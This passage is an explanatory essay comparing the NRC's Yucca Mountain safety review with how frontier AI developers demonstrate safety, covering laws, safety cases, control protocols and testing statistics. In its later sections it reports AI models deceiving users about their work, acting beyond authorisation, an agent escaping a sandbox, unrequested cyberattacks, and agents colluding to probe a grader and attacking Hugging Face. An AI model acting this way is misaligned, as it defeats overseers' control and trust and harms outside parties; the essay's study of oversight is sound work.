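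The NRC's *Knowledge Management Roadmap of the Regulatory Development and Safety Review*, a history by the agency's technical staff, answers the broader complaint that the repository relies only on its engineered parts. It says the rock below the tunnels also protects people, because plutonium-242 can take hundreds of thousands of years to pass through part of it. This answer is good for plutonium but weaker for technetium-99, which the rock does not hold back and which matters most in the period when Nevada was most worried about missing shields. Once an element that the rock does not hold back reaches the water table, it can take from about ten years to several thousand to reach the boundary.

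### Human error

The department's calculation included badly made waste packages but left out departures from the repository's design and mistakes in placing the waste. The department argued that its quality assurance programme would prevent serious departures and mistakes, so any that did occur would have little effect on the dose.

Nevada replied that the department had described its programme without estimating how often people would still make mistakes. The state argued that no programme could bring the chance of human error below the NRC's cut-off of one in 10,000 over 10,000 years. With 11,629 packages to place, the chance of a serious mistake would have to be below about one in 116 million for each package.

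The department could still leave out mistakes that would hardly change the dose, which probably included misplacing a single package. But a mistake in the design, or one that workers repeated in every tunnel, could affect thousands of packages. The board ruled that the department had to judge human errors by the same criteria as other events, although it could take its quality assurance into account. This seems right, since the drum that later burst in New Mexico held a forbidden mixture that had got past the repository's checks.

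In January 2011 Nevada, the department and the NRC's staff still disagreed about how the board's rulings affected these objections. None of the objections reached a hearing on the evidence.

### The attempt to withdraw

By then the department no longer wanted the licence. President Obama's administration had decided that Yucca Mountain was not an option and planned to appoint a commission to propose another strategy. In March 2010 the department asked the licensing board for permission to withdraw its application, but it did not claim to have found that the repository would be unsafe.

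In June the board refused to let the department withdraw its application. Congress had ordered the NRC to consider the application and reach a decision, and the judges held that the department could not prevent this by withdrawing. The department closed its Yucca Mountain office that September anyway.

The commissioners took until September 2011 to announce that they were evenly divided on whether to overturn the board's refusal to let the applicant withdraw its application. One of the five did not take part, and the tie left the refusal in place. But because money was short, the commissioners also told the board to finish its immediate business, and it suspended the hearing on 30 September with the application still pending.

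The staff's review had also stopped. Judge Raymond Randolph of the D.C. Circuit later accused the NRC's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, of "a systematic campaign of noncompliance". Citing the agency's inspector general, Randolph wrote that Jaczko had ordered the staff to end the review in October 2010 and to remove key findings from its reports. In 2011 the staff published its technical work without conclusions on whether the repository met the rules.

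### The order to resume

South Carolina and Washington, two states with nuclear waste that might have gone to the mountain, asked the D.C. Circuit for a writ of mandamus, an order that makes officials carry out a legal duty. In August 2012 the court put the case on hold so that Congress could say whether it wanted the review to continue. Congress passed nothing on the subject. A year later, in *In re Aiken County* (2013), the court voted two to one to order the NRC to resume the review.

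Judge Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that an agency must carry out a law while it has money to do so, even if it dislikes the policy or doubts that Congress will pay for the rest of the work. The NRC still had $11.1 million for the review. The court took no position on whether the repository was safe or whether the department could withdraw its application.

Chief Judge Merrick Garland, who dissented, thought the order would make the NRC do "a useless thing". He expected the agency to spend its money unpacking its boxes and packing them up again. When the NRC still expected the case to go ahead, it had asked for $99.1 million for a single year. When the case was suspended, 288 contentions remained, and the parties had named over 100 expert witnesses for the first phase alone. The department could afford less than two months of hearings.

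He was too pessimistic about the technical review, which the staff did finish, but he was right that $11.1 million would not pay for a decision.

### What the staff found

The commissioners told the staff in November 2013 to complete its five-volume Safety Evaluation Report. The volume on safety after closure, the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report Related to Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Wastes* (2014), came out in October 2014. The staff found "with reasonable expectation" that the department had shown compliance with the limits on individual dose, groundwater contamination and the effects of drilling. It accepted the department's calculated doses, the highest mean being 2.0 mrem a year, and found that the repository had multiple barriers.

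#### Checking one model with another

The NRC staff had been preparing for this review for two decades. In 1992 the NRC showed it could carry out its own performance assessment of a repository. It then developed its model with its research contractor, the Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses.

Before the application arrived, the staff used the model to decide where mistakes would matter most. The department had promised further information on 293 technical points, of which the staff ranked 41 as highly significant for risk, 92 as moderately significant and 160 as less significant. The most important subjects included corrosion of the packages and shields, the chance of a volcanic eruption, and the movement of radioactive material in groundwater.

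During the review, the staff compared the inputs that most affected the department's results with those that had most affected their own, and found the two rankings similar. The NRC's researchers also tested titanium themselves and confirmed that temperature makes little difference to how fast it corrodes within the range expected in the repository.

Elsewhere the staff extended the department's analysis. The department had assumed that the drip shields would be at 60°C when rock fell on them, but they could be hotter in the early millennia, and some measures of the metal's strength fall by about 30% between 60°C and 120°C. The staff analysed a case in which the plates were 30% thinner and the tunnels had collapsed completely. The chance that a plate would rupture rose from about 1% to about 5%. Only earthquakes with less than one chance in two million a year could cause such loads, so the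 chance that any one shield would rupture in the first 12,000 years is below about 3 in 10,000. The staff concluded that the difference would not matter for the dose.

This work makes a programming mistake or a badly neglected process less likely. It gives less protection against mistaken assumptions about the mountain, because both teams used data from the same site, much of it collected by the department. In 1990 a second team with its own computer program would probably also have assumed that very little water entered the rock.

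#### What the finding took for granted

The staff's approval of several parts of the calculation depended on the shields. The department expected about 297 mm of rain and snow a year in the cooler, wetter climate it projected for most of the first 10,000 years. On average, about 22 mm of that would reach the repository's depth and about 2 mm would drip into the tunnels. The staff decided that errors in the 2 mm estimate were unimportant for that period because intact shields would keep the water off the packages.

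The staff used similar reasoning about localized corrosion, which eats into small areas of metal instead of thinning the whole surface. In the first 12,000 years, the packages could be hot enough for dripping water to start this kind of corrosion. The staff thought the corrosion was unlikely to breach the packages because the shields would keep the water away. If Nevada had persuaded the judges that the department could not count on having shields, the staff would have had to reconsider both conclusions.

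The rules settled other difficult questions in advance. For the period after 10,000 years, the NRC prescribed a range of 10 to 100 mm a year for the water percolating deep into the mountain. It also allowed the department to use a constant representative corrosion rate. The staff had to check that the chosen rate was suitable, but not that corrosion would stay constant for a million years. A finding of compliance is therefore a narrower claim than a prediction that the real dose will be 2 mrem.

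#### Land and water

The staff still did not recommend authorising construction. According to the NRC, the department failed two requirements because it did not own the repository site or have rights to the water needed to build and run the repository. Congress would have had to reserve the land permanently, and Nevada had refused to grant the water rights.

The land and water requirements had nothing to do with radiation in the distant future. Congress could have solved the land problem with a few pages of legislation, while the million-year calculation had taken decades. But the requirements gave Nevada practical means of opposition that the physics did not, because the state could refuse the water and use its votes in Congress to resist a land law.

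### A finding without a hearing

The NRC's technical staff reviewed the million-year demonstration and accepted it, but the NRC itself has not approved it. When the staff published its conclusions on safety after closure, the NRC warned that those conclusions did not indicate whether it might authorise construction. The judges could have disagreed with the staff on any contested point, and the commissioners could have disagreed with both.

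A hearing would have let opponents choose many of the questions used to test the calculation. During its review, the staff often asked the department for more information, but it decided what to ask. At a hearing, Nevada could have questioned the department's witnesses about the 2007 results for a repository without shields, and called its own specialists on corrosion and volcanoes. Its attorney general, Catherine Cortez Masto, had complained in 2009 that the staff might finish its evaluation without specifically answering the objections the judges had admitted. She feared that this would in effect decide the staff's testimony before the hearing began.

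The judges might still have ruled for the department. Its projected doses were far below the limits, and many of the objections might have turned out to be trivial or mistaken. Hearings also have limits, because nobody can produce measurements from year 500,000. But although the million-year demonstration passed the staff's review, the department never had to defend its most doubtful assumptions at a hearing against people who wanted to prove them wrong.

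### From 2016 to 2026

In May 2016 the staff published a supplement on contaminated groundwater beyond the site boundary, adding to the department's environmental impact statement. The hearing and the commissioners' review still had to be completed. President Trump's first administration asked Congress for money to restart the case, but Congress did not provide it.

In Trump's second term, the government has looked for volunteer states instead. In July 2026, after considering 28 applications from 26 states, the Department of Energy announced preliminary agreements with Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho as possible hosts for "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses". The Pahrump Valley Times' *‘Yucca Mountain is dead’* reports that these sites could make and enrich fuel and also dispose of it permanently. The department presented the campuses as a source of jobs and investment.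 The agreements do not commit any state to accept a permanent repository, and nobody has yet shown that a site in any of the five could meet a long-term dose limit.

The NRC is also trying to reduce the amount of waste that needs a deep repository. In June 2026 it proposed changes to 10 CFR Part 61, its rules for low-level waste, to cover the most radioactive kind, such as used reactor components and some radiation sources used in cancer treatment. Existing rules direct this material to a deep repository. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, called that "a regulatory dead end" in Power Magazine's *NRC Charts a Disposal Path for Nuclear Waste*. He said nearly 80% of the material by volume might be suitable for disposal near the surface, if an analysis of the site supported that. The proposal does not reclassify high-level waste, so it offers no new route for the spent fuel that would have gone to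 Yucca Mountain.

Cortez Masto, now a senator, and her Nevada colleague Jacky Rosen reintroduced a bill in August 2026 to end the project. Portuondo (2026), in *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal*, notes that the bill fits the administration's push for a voluntary programme. The Pahrump Valley Times' *Nevada senators want to ensure Yucca Mountain nuclear repository ‘remains dead’* reports that it would revoke the licensing proceeding and repeal the federal provision that still makes the mountain the country's only designated repository site. The Department of Energy told reporters that it also expected Congress would need to change that provision. Earlier versions of the bill, from 2018, 2019 and 2024, did not become law.

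## What AI developers are asked to show about future behaviour

The rules for Yucca Mountain set a dose limit and the period over which the Department of Energy had to show that the repository would meet it. Nobody has set a comparable limit or period for the most capable AI systems, which the industry calls frontier models. Most rules for these models instead require developers to assess the risks by their own methods, publish a description of those methods and follow it.

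### European law

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55, which took effect in August 2025, requires these developers to test the model, partly by trying to provoke bad behaviour, to assess and mitigate systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the model from attackers. The Act doesn't set a numerical limit on the remaining risk or a period over which it must stay low.

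Developers can use a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 to show that they comply with the Act. Each signatory writes a safety framework, sets its own limit on acceptable risk, and undertakes not to proceed with a model that exceeds it. The signatory also sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model and keeps it up to date. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed to reconsider its reports on its most capable models at least every six months. Developers don't have to predict a model's behaviour for any fixed period.

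### State laws in America

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk, and to report on their risk assessments when they release a new model. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. SB 53 was the first such law, and New York and Illinois followed. New York adopted the same definition and requires identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

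The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a large developer from releasing a model if that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". This required a level of safety, though a vague one. The amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 replaced this requirement with California's less demanding approach. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). A new office in the state's financial regulator will be able to write further rules.

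Developers also have to report critical safety incidents. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* gives a definition that includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The definition excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. This exclusion is sensible because developers should be free to look for bad behaviour, but it means the state may learn of some warning signs only if the developer chooses to publish them.

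Illinois enacted SB 315 in the summer of 2026. It resembles the other two laws but adds a yearly independent outside audit. Audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The developer must review its framework every year and publish any important change within 30 days, with a justification. It must also tell a state agency about catastrophic risks from using models inside the company, normally every three months, and report critical incidents within 72 hours (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

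The auditor checks whether a developer complies with the Act's framework requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An audit can catch a developer that promised tests and didn't run them. But a developer could do everything it promised and still release a dangerous model if the promises were weak or the tests missed the danger. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

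| Source of the demand | Level of safety | Process or disclosure | Period of safe behaviour to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Mitigate systemic risks; no figure | Both | None |
| EU code of practice | The developer chooses | Both | None |
| New York RAISE Act | None | Both | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | None | Both, with yearly audits from 2028 | None |
| Developers' own frameworks | The developer chooses | Mainly process | None |

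### The developers' own rules

Leading developers had written safety policies before any of these laws existed. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, compares them. The policies describe abilities that would make a model dangerous, tests for those abilities, and conditions for halting development if the safeguards are too weak. OpenAI's policy is its Preparedness Framework. Its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets the Californian and European rules.

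A company can rewrite its own policy. In 2025, a policy at Anthropic, another leading developer, called for "an affirmative case" that the company had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to acceptable levels (quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*). In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules", and called for mandatory national regulation.

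OpenAI's leaders have since suggested that developers should have to show adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross an agreed capability threshold. The Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. They did not settle how anyone would enforce the thresholds. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not reflect improvements that come from reasoning step by step. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal code. A threshold like this would determine when a developer has to make its case, but not what evidence would be enough.

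### How a safety case works

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Take a hypothetical AI agent (a model that can use software tools to carry out tasks) that writes code inside a company:

- *Claim.* The agent will not send confidential files outside the company.
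- *Argument.* It is unlikely to try. If it does try, the isolated computer it runs on will block the transfer, and if that fails, a monitor will alert someone in time to stop it.
- *Evidence.* The company has results from tests of the agent, attempts to break out of the computer, and drills with the monitoring staff.
- *Conditions.* The company uses this version of the model, gives it only the listed tools, and always has somebody on duty.

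Writing the argument down lets a reviewer look for its weak steps. If the staff often sleep through alerts, for example, the last step fails however good the monitor is. The conditions also show when the argument no longer applies. The company needs a new one if it gives the agent an email account, even if the model hasn't changed.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers explain in this way why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began sketching such cases the same year, and warned against expecting the first ones to give high confidence. It thought most of the crucial details would depend on scientific debate about experiments, however well organised the argument was.

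In *A sketch of an AI control safety case*, Korbak, Clymer and colleagues (2025), some of them at the Institute, worked through an example in which an imaginary developer wants to show that an agent working inside the company won't steal sensitive data. The developer doesn't assume that the agent is trustworthy, and has a red team, a group that plays the attacker, build versions of the model that deliberately try to steal data in a copy of the real working environment. The case then depends on three claims: that the red team drew out the model's full ability to steal, that the safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the test, and that the developer extrapolated cautiously from the test to real use. The red team's results are mainly evidence about the first claim, because the other two concern real use, where nobody has run the experiment.

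### OpenAI's guidelines for training

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published early guidelines for safety cases that cover the training of its models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

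The guidelines apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. They don't cover the use of finished models, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. The developer should look for tasks on which a model can earn a high score by cheating, and fix them so that training doesn't reinforce cheating. It should run the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and keep records of the model's actions that nobody can alter. Automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, because training on it could teach the model to hide its intentions.

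According to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, the rules also require someone from another team to look for holes in the case and write a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. The senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. The company should also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if someone later finds a flaw that undermines the case, such as a new security hole.

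The guidelines also call for training to stop automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. An incident eight days earlier shows why this could help. An agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a gap and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the company took about another two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In August, OpenAI had said it expected teams to pause within 30 minutes if they couldn't rule out a false alarm for a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The monitor worked, but a safety case that relied on a 30-minute response would have been wrong that day.

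In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a commentary on the guidelines, Zvi Mowshowitz thought they would be far better than existing practice if OpenAI fully carried them out. He doubted they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and worried about relying on a list of known risks. He also wanted a model's attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. This seems right, because a blocked attempt is evidence against any argument that relies on the model not trying to misbehave.

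### Putting probabilities on AI risks

A safety case doesn't need numbers, and the EU's code accepts qualitative estimates of risk. But without a number, two reviewers may both call a risk "low" and mean different things. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto and colleagues, 2025) describes an approach based on methods from nuclear power and aerospace, in which an assessor traces the steps by which a system's abilities could lead to harm, assigns each outcome to a band of likelihood and severity, and records the evidence and assumptions.

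A very simple version might go as follows, with invented numbers. People make 10,000 attempts a year to get help from a model with a serious cyberattack. The safeguards stop 99% of them, so 100 get through. If the model's help turns 2% of those from failures into successes, the expected number of extra attacks is

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2 a year.

If the safeguards stopped 99.9% of attempts instead, the result would be 0.2. But attackers learn from one another. Once somebody posts a way past the safeguards online, thousands of attempts may succeed, and the 99% measured last month no longer applies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun to explore structured ways to estimate the remaining risk from tests of safeguards.

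Researchers have turned to expert elicitation where data are missing, as the Department of Energy did for volcanoes. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe a pilot study in which specialists used results from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, to estimate probabilities for a risk scenario. They found the method promising but in need of improvement, and stressed that a model's abilities are only an indicator of risk. A model that solves more exercises can probably help a criminal more, but somebody has to judge how much more, and how many criminals will use it.

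*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that AI safety practices often fit poorly with established risk management, and that much of this work has no stable scientific consensus behind it because the technology changes quickly. An elicited probability may therefore go out of date within months, when a developer releases a better model or attackers find a new method.

### How much a clean test record proves

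For some kinds of failure, a developer can simply run the system many times and count. Suppose it fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To bound p with 95% confidence, a tester finds the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

So 300 trials without a failure support the claim that the system fails at most about 1% of the time.

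| Highest failure rate to claim | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

If one trial fails, the bound rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and the tester needs 4.7 million trials to support the one-in-a-million claim.

Software is easy to copy, so developers can sometimes run three million trials. With 1,000 copies running at once, the test would take about three weeks if each task takes ten minutes, but more than eight years if each takes a whole day. Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high. A service that handles ten million tasks a day could meet that rate and still fail ten times a day, which is tolerable for a wrong answer about train times but not for a cyberattack.

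Engineers met this problem decades ago with the software that flies airliners, for which a common target was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. At that rate, the 3/*n* rule calls for about 340,000 years of failure-free testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, showed how little a clean record says about the future. If testers begin with no view about the failure rate and then see no failure for a time *T*, the probability of no failure during a further time *t* is

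*T*/(*T* + *t*).

After 30 days without a failure, the chance of another 30 is 50%, and the chance of a failure-free year is only about 8%. Testers with good reasons to expect few failures can claim higher chances, but then much of their confidence comes from those reasons and not from the test.

Adding a second safeguard can reduce the testing needed if the two safeguards fail independently. If each fails once in 1,000 trials, both will then fail together once in a million, and a tester can bound each rate with 3,000 trials. But Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, pointed out that somebody still has to establish the independence. Checking it directly means looking for occasions when both fail, which would again take millions of trials. AI developers face the same difficulty because they rely on several safeguards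 at once. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four layers of protection, so that others can help if one fails. That should make the system safer, but multiplying the layers' failure rates could make it look far safer than it is, since a model capable of escaping its sandbox may also be good at avoiding the monitor.

### When use differs from the test

The 3/*n* bound applies only if the tests are a fair sample of later use. Suppose a model never fails on ordinary tasks but misuses an administrator's password in 1% of the tasks where it has one. If one test in 10,000 includes a password, the overall failure rate in testing is one in a million. If customers supply a password in one task out of ten, the same model's failure rate in use is one in 1,000, a thousand times higher. If none of the tests included a password, even a billion of them would not detect this failure.

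The tester also has to notice every failure. If the grader catches only half of them, the bound rises from 3/*n* to 6/*n*. If the developer retrains the model to pass the tests it failed, those tests no longer show how it would do on tasks it hasn't seen. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports failures that the company's existing tests had not captured, which it found after a small number of staff started using a model designed to work on long tasks. A model that works for longer has more opportunities to take an unwanted action. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole tasks and then restored limited access. Trial use was a better guide than the earlier tests because it was closer to the work the model would do, but it could reveal these failures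 only after they had happened.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 as the successor to GPT-6 Astra, which it had launched in September. It shelved the plan after internal tests, and later said little more than that it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, in that it didn't always tell users accurately what it had or hadn't done. She said it also carried on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

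*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and reporting its work. Jain described a trade-off in which OpenAI had made progress against "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets difficult, but greater persistence can also lead a model to push past a limit when it should stop and ask.

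The tests worked here, since they revealed a problem before the public had the model. But deciding to withhold a model takes much less evidence than claiming that it is safe. A few clear cases of deception are enough to show that a model deceives people, whereas a few hundred honest answers would not rule out deception in about 1% of answers.

The case also shows that extrapolating from one version to the next is unreliable, because the newer model behaved worse in the two respects Jain described. UK AISI saw a similar change a generation earlier. The Next Web reported that, with OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks switched off, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra carried out an unrequested attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's long record of good behaviour may therefore be weak evidence about its successor, and developers now release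 successors every few months.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, attackers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. On 20 July OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own agents, which it had been testing for hacking ability. OpenAI published its findings in the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

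METR also investigated, and in a report that August it described about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. They had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the program that scored the test worked, rather than to steal the answers.

This makes the usual calculation of failure rates unreliable, and a larger sample would not fix it. If 1,200 independent agents had all behaved well, the 3/*n* rule would have put the failure rate at no more than 0.25%. But agents that exchange messages aren't independent. One agent's discovery can spread to hundreds of others, so 1,200 runs may provide little more evidence than one. The testers had also assumed that the sandbox would contain whatever the agents did. It did not, and the test harmed an outside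 company.

OpenAI afterwards paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In August it said that its largest planned training run was still on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment", as quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone, and now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. Teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the new system or contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. If they fail, OpenAI learns something about containing those models, but it has to repeat the test for each more capable model.

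## Where the comparison between the repository and AI systems holds and fails

Researchers often compare AI with nuclear technology, usually bombs and reactors. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including early attempts to control nuclear technology, deterrence, international inspection and the safety rules for power stations. Nobody seems to have compared approving an AI system with licensing a waste repository at any length, so the comparison is still an untested argument.

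Some researchers have made parts of the comparison between the repository and AI systems. *Taking control* (2023) proposes forbidding AI projects above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer can show that they are safe, and gives the NRC's limit on cancer risk from reactors as an example of a fixed threshold. Hatz reports that Wasil, Clymer and colleagues make a similar proposal under the name "affirmative safety". *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) likens AI to nuclear technology in its consequences, because failures could be catastrophic and irreversible, but not in its physics.

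### The objection to nuclear analogies

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers, calls it "conceptually flawed" to base AI policy on nuclear technology, for three reasons. AI has uses throughout the economy, while the most geopolitically important use of fission is in weapons. Governments can restrict access to plutonium and enriched uranium, but AI has no ingredient that is as easy to control. And a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees.

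Two of the commentary's points matter here. The third, about having or not having a bomb, has no bearing on a repository, as the commentary is about treaties against the spread of weapons. The Department of Energy had to limit one hypothetical person's exposure to one kind of harm, radiation. An AI system can harm many sorts of people in many ways, so there is no obvious equivalent of the millirem. Software is also easy to copy, which makes some mistakes with AI impossible to reverse.

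The commentary suggests other models for regulating AI, such as the US Food and Drug Administration. But the FDA also makes companies show a new drug is safe before they sell it, so AI regulators would still have to decide what evidence is enough.

Hatz defends nuclear comparisons by arguing that even when a nuclear policy would not work for AI, it is useful to know why. This is reasonable, but Yucca Mountain is a single project that never reached a verdict, so it can suggest problems to look for but cannot show how often they occur.

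### Extrapolating from tests

In both cases the evidence covers a small part of what the developer claims. The Department of Energy tested its alloy for five years and made claims about how it would perform over a million years. The NRC accepts in its rule that the demonstration will rely on complex models supported by limited data, and that expert judgment may supplement the data. An AI developer tests its system on some tasks, but customers will later give it different ones.

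Suppose that a share *u* of those later tasks is unlike anything in the tests. After *n* tests without a failure, the developer can claim only that the overall failure rate is at most about

(1 − *u*) × 3/*n* + *u*,

because the system might fail on every unfamiliar task. With three million clean tests and 1% unfamiliar tasks, the bound is about 1%, and almost all of it comes from the tasks nobody tested. More tests of the same kind would hardly lower it. The developer needs a reason to expect good behaviour on unfamiliar tasks, just as the department needed a reason to expect that the alloy would go on corroding slowly.

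The department could draw on physics and chemistry to support its case. Radioactive decay and groundwater flow follow known laws, although the calculated groundwater flow changed greatly when specialists revised their picture of the mountain. Geologists can also study very old deposits. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Final thoughts* (2025) reports considerable progress in using natural systems of geologic age to quantify long extrapolations. No comparable theory predicts what a trained model will do in a new situation, and AI systems are too new to provide similar long-term evidence.

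AI developers also find it harder to list what could go wrong. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues that engineers in older industries list all the hazards before operation, but AI developers cannot, because they discover new capabilities and risks only in tests that resemble real use. It suggests narrower claims, such as those about one type of task or group of users. The department could also have missed a hazard, but its waste would not have developed new capabilities after the review.

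Ordinary engineering can contribute more to an AI system's safety where the surroundings are simple. *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (2023) presents a safety case for a hypothetical robot that uses AI on a British nuclear site. It acknowledges that such a case can appear difficult or impossible to the nuclear industry, but proposes a way to make one that relies partly on the robot's environment being generally well constrained. If a robot cannot reach anything fragile, its safety depends less on what its software decides. This argument is much weaker for an agent with internet access.

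### Fixing people by rule

The EPA avoided predicting how people will live in the future by giving the hypothetical person present-day habits, and an AI regulator could define a typical user in the same way.

However, people near the repository would mostly suffer harm rather than cause it. If the hypothetical person drank twice as much well water, the dose from drinking it would double, but no more waste would escape from the mountain. An AI user who finds a way past the safeguards, on the other hand, might raise the failure rate from almost zero to almost 100%, and then tell others how to do it. An AI regulator that assumed attackers would keep using today's methods would leave much of the danger out of its calculation.

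The EPA's approach to drilling is more useful for AI. Nobody could give a probability that someone would drill through a waste package, so the EPA requires the department to assume that it happens and show how well the repository withstands it. An AI developer can likewise assume that someone has defeated one safeguard and test how much harm the others prevent. Korbak, Clymer and colleagues similarly assumed that an agent might try to steal data.

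### The period and the statistic

Suppose an AI service handles two million tasks a day and causes one serious accident per 100 million tasks on average. The chance of at least one accident is about 45% over 30 days and more than 99.9% over a year. The service would meet a rule that allowed up to a 50% chance of an accident over 30 days, but not one that allowed the same chance over a year.

The choice of statistic also matters. A model that causes 1,000 accidents costing $10,000 each does $10 million of damage. A model with a one in 100 chance of causing a single $1 billion accident has the same expected damage. Both models would pass or fail the same limit on mean damage, although many people would be far more worried about the billion-dollar accident.

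A badly chosen compliance period can favour a bad design. Rodney Ewing, who reviewed the calculations for Yucca Mountain and the New Mexico repository, explains how in *Standards & Regulations for the Geologic Disposal of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2011). If a rule ends at the time of peak dose, the worst repository gets the shortest compliance period, because a leaky repository reaches its peak early and a good one may take a million years. The EPA avoided this by ending the period at one million years for any design. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by requiring safe behaviour only until the developer replaces the model, since the developer could then shorten the period by releasing replacements more often.

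AI models change far faster than the NRC reviews applications. The NRC's staff published their findings on the repository's long-term safety more than six years after the department applied, though they had stopped work for part of that time. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* argues that AI governance must operate at "software speed".

The NRC's rule lets the Department of Energy make some changes to the repository without permission, but the department must ask if a change could cause a malfunction with a different result from any it has already evaluated. Certifiers of AI systems could use the same test, which would let a developer correct a chatbot's spelling without a new review, but not give it control of a computer. But retraining a model for one purpose can alter its behaviour in other ways, so the developer may not know whether a change is minor until it has repeated the tests.

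### Who does the assessment, and what the system does in response

Under the EPA's rule, the NRC judges compliance by the mean dose calculated in the Department of Energy's own performance assessments. AI developers also do most of the testing of their own products. But the department did not choose the dose limit, and the NRC spent two decades developing a separate model to check the department's work. Leading AI developers usually decide how much risk is acceptable, design the tests and judge the results themselves.

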